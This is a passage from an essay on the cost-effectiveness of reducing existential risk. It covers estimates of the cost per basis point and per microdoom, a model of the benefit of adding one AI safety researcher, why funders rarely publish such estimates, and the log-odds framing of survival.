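| A later estimate for AI safety work | $120 million | $1.2 million |
| *.01% Fund* | $100 million to $1 billion | $1 million to $10 million |
| A vast public project that removed a 100% risk | $3 billion | $30 million |
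| Present lives at $5,000 each | $4 billion | $40 million |
| Americans' own lives at Jones's $10 million each | $340 billion | $3.4 billion |

The last figure is at least 340 times what the proposed fund would pay, even though it counts only the 340 million people in the United States. If reductions are available at the fund's prices, they are worth far more to the public than they cost, and governments should be buying many of them. Otherwise, the lower prices in the table are too optimistic.

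A certainty premium of 50% or even 100% would be impossible to detect in these estimates, because they vary a thousandfold. The median cost for AI safety research was $27 million per basis point, but the mean was about $94 billion because the research achieved almost nothing in a few of the simulations. A separate estimate for a project to scale up food production after a nuclear war was $260 million per basis point, with a 70% chance that the true figure lay between $2.2 million and $2.7 billion.

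### How much risk does one career remove?

Donors mostly pay for people's time, so another approach is to ask how many microdooms one more safety researcher would avert. A simple model from 2023 gives 49. It assumes that a workforce of 100,000 would be ideal and would lower existential risk by 20 percentage points in all, starting from a higher baseline. It also assumes logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of the workforce removes about the same amount of risk. The answer fits this formula, where n is the number of people already in the field:

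risk removed = 20% × ln(n + 1) / ln(100,001)

The formula gives a reduction of 10.181 percentage points with 350 people and 10.186 with 351, a difference of 49 microdooms. The difference made by one more person falls quickly as the field grows. The last column of the table is based on an assumed career cost of $6 million, or $200,000 a year for 30 years.

| People already in the field | Microdooms averted by one more career | Cost per microdoom |
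|---|---|---|
| 350 | 49 | $120,000 |
| 1,000 | 17 | $350,000 |
| 3,500 | 5 | $1.2 million |
| 10,000 | 1.7 | $3.5 million |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | $35 million |

If the field has ten times as many people, each new person adds about a tenth as much benefit. The field's ideal size matters much less, since raising it from 100,000 to 10 million lowers the estimate only from 49 to 35. Using the estimate of 49 today therefore requires checking how much the field has grown since 2023.

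The formula is least plausible when there are few researchers. It implies that a single researcher working alone would lower the risk of existential catastrophe by 1.2 percentage points, and that the first 350 would achieve as much as the next 99,650. Other assumptions give quite different answers. If growing the field from 350 people to 10,000 lowered the risk by 10 percentage points at a steady rate, each new career would avert 10 microdooms. If the existing 350 had already lowered it by 10 points, they would have averted an average of 286 microdooms each, but a typical researcher would account for only 31, because a few people do most of the valuable work.

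All these versions assume that safety research helps. Some of its funders worry that the safety community also drew attention to powerful AI and helped to found the companies now racing to build it. If so, part of the community's effect has been to add microdooms.

### Why grantmakers seldom publish estimates

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, publishes detailed estimates of what its recommended health charities achieve per dollar. Trazzi (2025) asked in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* whether anyone did the same for AI safety charities, for example by estimating how much a $10 million donation would reduce the risk of extinction. Several people who make or study such grants replied that almost nobody does.

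Michael Dickens, a researcher who has built such estimates, explained that an analyst would have to make up many of the inputs, that readers would disagree about them, and that changing them would radically change the result. He still thinks people should make more of these estimates, because a rough number at least makes their beliefs explicit.

Giving her personal view, Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at the large funder Open Philanthropy, pointed to how quickly the field changes. A research method can go out of fashion within a few years, and a group that works with one political party may lose much of its value after an election. GiveWell, by contrast, can rely on trials that took longer than most of the AI safety field has existed. Zabel added that few small and medium-sized donors would use the estimates, and that comparing AI safety with global health means taking a position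 on difficult questions, such as how much future people matter.

Funders also have incentives not to publish their assessments. Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, noted in a reply that the field is small and close-knit, so anyone who publishes a harsh assessment must be able to take criticism. Open Philanthropy and Longview, which advises large donors, will get their money whether they publish or not, and publishing exposes them to criticism. A member of Longview's staff said that it does use cost-effectiveness estimates when it advises donors who give more than $100,000 a year. The fact that funders rarely show their calculations therefore doesn't mean that they ignore the size of a risk reduction.

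Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suggested publishing what an extra million dollars would achieve under each of several stated worldviews. This approach would suit the choice between complete and partial measures, because much of the disagreement about a ban comes from different assumptions about baseline risk. By April 2026, Manifund had published one analysis, of people who make YouTube videos about AI safety, and was not preparing any others.

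### Scoring survival in log-odds

Researchers who think humanity will probably not survive have another difficulty with percentage points, because even very good work may seem to add almost nothing. In 2022 Yudkowsky proposed a different unit, log-odds. According to Ladish's *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he wanted people to maximise the log-odds of humanity's survival and think of this as dying with dignity. The proposal appeared on April Fool's Day, but only the title and one of the answers were jokes.

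The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% raises the odds from 1/99 to 2/98, slightly more than doubling them. Raising it from 98% to 99% multiplies the odds by the same factor, from 49 to 99, so both steps add the same amount to the log-odds.

This makes sense as a way of measuring progress. Suppose a certain amount of good work always doubles the odds of survival. It would raise the chance from 1% to 2%, from 50% to 67%, or from 98% to 99%. A researcher who starts at 1% has done as much as one who starts at 50%, even though the first gains one percentage point and the second gains 17. Yudkowsky wanted a goal that people could make progress towards without first persuading themselves that the situation was better than it was. Ladish finds this framing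 demotivating and depressing. He prefers to look for "outs", a card player's term for the cards that could still turn a losing hand into a winning one.

A commenter on *.01% Fund* proposed a third scale, the proportional rise in the chance of survival. Removing an independent 1% risk of extinction adds a full percentage point to the chance of survival if there are no other dangers, but only a hundredth of a point if other dangers are 99% likely to kill everyone. In both cases, it multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.01.

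| Change in the chance of survival | Percentage points | Proportional rise | Factor by which the odds improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 100% | 2.02 |
| 50% to 51% | 1 | 2% | 1.04 |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 1% | 2.02 |
| 99% to 100% | 1 | 1% | Infinite |

The bottom row shows how the choice of scale can create a certainty premium. On the log-odds scale, the step to complete safety is worth infinitely more than any other, although it saves no more expected lives than the step before it. The scale also gives more weight to going from 99% to 99.9% than to going from 90% to 95%, even though the second change adds more than five times as many percentage points. Once the remaining risk is low, each further tenfold cut scores nearly the same. This resembles the habit of thinking in proportions that may explain some of the results in psychology.

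Log-odds rank plans correctly if people first work out humanity's overall chance of survival under each plan and then convert it, because a higher chance always has higher log-odds. Averaging the log-odds of each plan's possible outcomes can misrank the plans. Suppose one plan is certain to give humanity a 60% chance of survival. Another is equally likely to leave humanity with a 90% chance or a 20% chance, for an overall chance of 55%. The two plans have exactly the same average log-odds, even though the overall chance of survival is five percentage points lower under the second.

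Averaging fails completely when a plan might guarantee survival. A plan with a one-in-a-thousand chance of making survival certain would have an infinite average score, even if it otherwise left only a 1% chance of survival. It would therefore rank above a plan that made survival 99.9% likely. A researcher who ranked plans this way would pursue even the most remote chance of a complete solution and neglect everything else.

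Yudkowsky did not recommend this, and his own pessimism puts him at the other end of the scale. Someone who uses log-odds and thinks humanity has a 1% chance of survival will see a rise to 2% as a real achievement, though it might otherwise seem hardly worth the effort. The unit therefore makes small improvements more attractive to the people most likely to use it.

### Do funders and researchers favour complete solutions?

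The funding discussions described here contain no figures on how money is split between complete and incremental approaches, though such figures may exist elsewhere. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that about $50 million went towards reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, and that roughly 400 people worked on alignment in 2022. These totals are old, and they don't show what the funding or the work was meant to achieve.

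*.01% Fund* shows a clear preference for large reductions in risk, though not for complete ones. A hundred projects that each averted one microdoom for $1 million would do as much good as one project that removed a basis point for $100 million, but the fund would strongly prefer the single project. One legitimate reason is that grantmakers need time to find and assess each project, so a hundred small grants take far more work than one big one. Another is that a tiny reduction is very hard to estimate reliably. The author also considered whether a target of one basis point might discourage people from trying to solve a whole problem. He thought this could happen in AI, where the remaining risk was large, and meant the fund mainly for other areas where it was clearer what would help.

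Stated research priorities are similarly weak evidence of how much organisations value eliminating risk entirely. MIRI (2024) announced that it had shifted from technical alignment research to public communication and policy, and it wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Its leaders think the danger is extreme and that alignment research is progressing too slowly, which is reason enough for the change even without a special preference for a complete solution. ARIA moved money from guaranteed general AI towards cybersecurity. Both organisations changed direction because of what they thought they could achieve, which could happen whatever value they place on eliminating risk.

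Even a complete list of grants would be hard to interpret. A grant for formal verification might support a narrow proof about a firewall or an attempt to guarantee the safety of all powerful AI. A campaign for a ban aims to eliminate the risk, but a grant to it only slightly raises the chance that governments adopt the ban. An analyst who sorted grants by their stated goals would confuse those goals with what the funders expect the grants to achieve.

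Funders could use their private estimates to test whether they pay more for projects that promise to eliminate a danger. For each grant, they would record the expected cut in total risk, the cost, and whether the project aimed to eliminate a danger or only reduce it. They could then compare the highest price per microdoom they accepted in each group. A funder that regularly paid $10 million per microdoom for elimination projects but rejected others at $2 million would need to explain the difference, perhaps by lower enforcement costs or an end to spending on safeguards. The funder would also have to make its estimates before deciding on the grant, because someone already drawn to a complete solution may overestimate its chance of success, which would hide the premium in the estimate.
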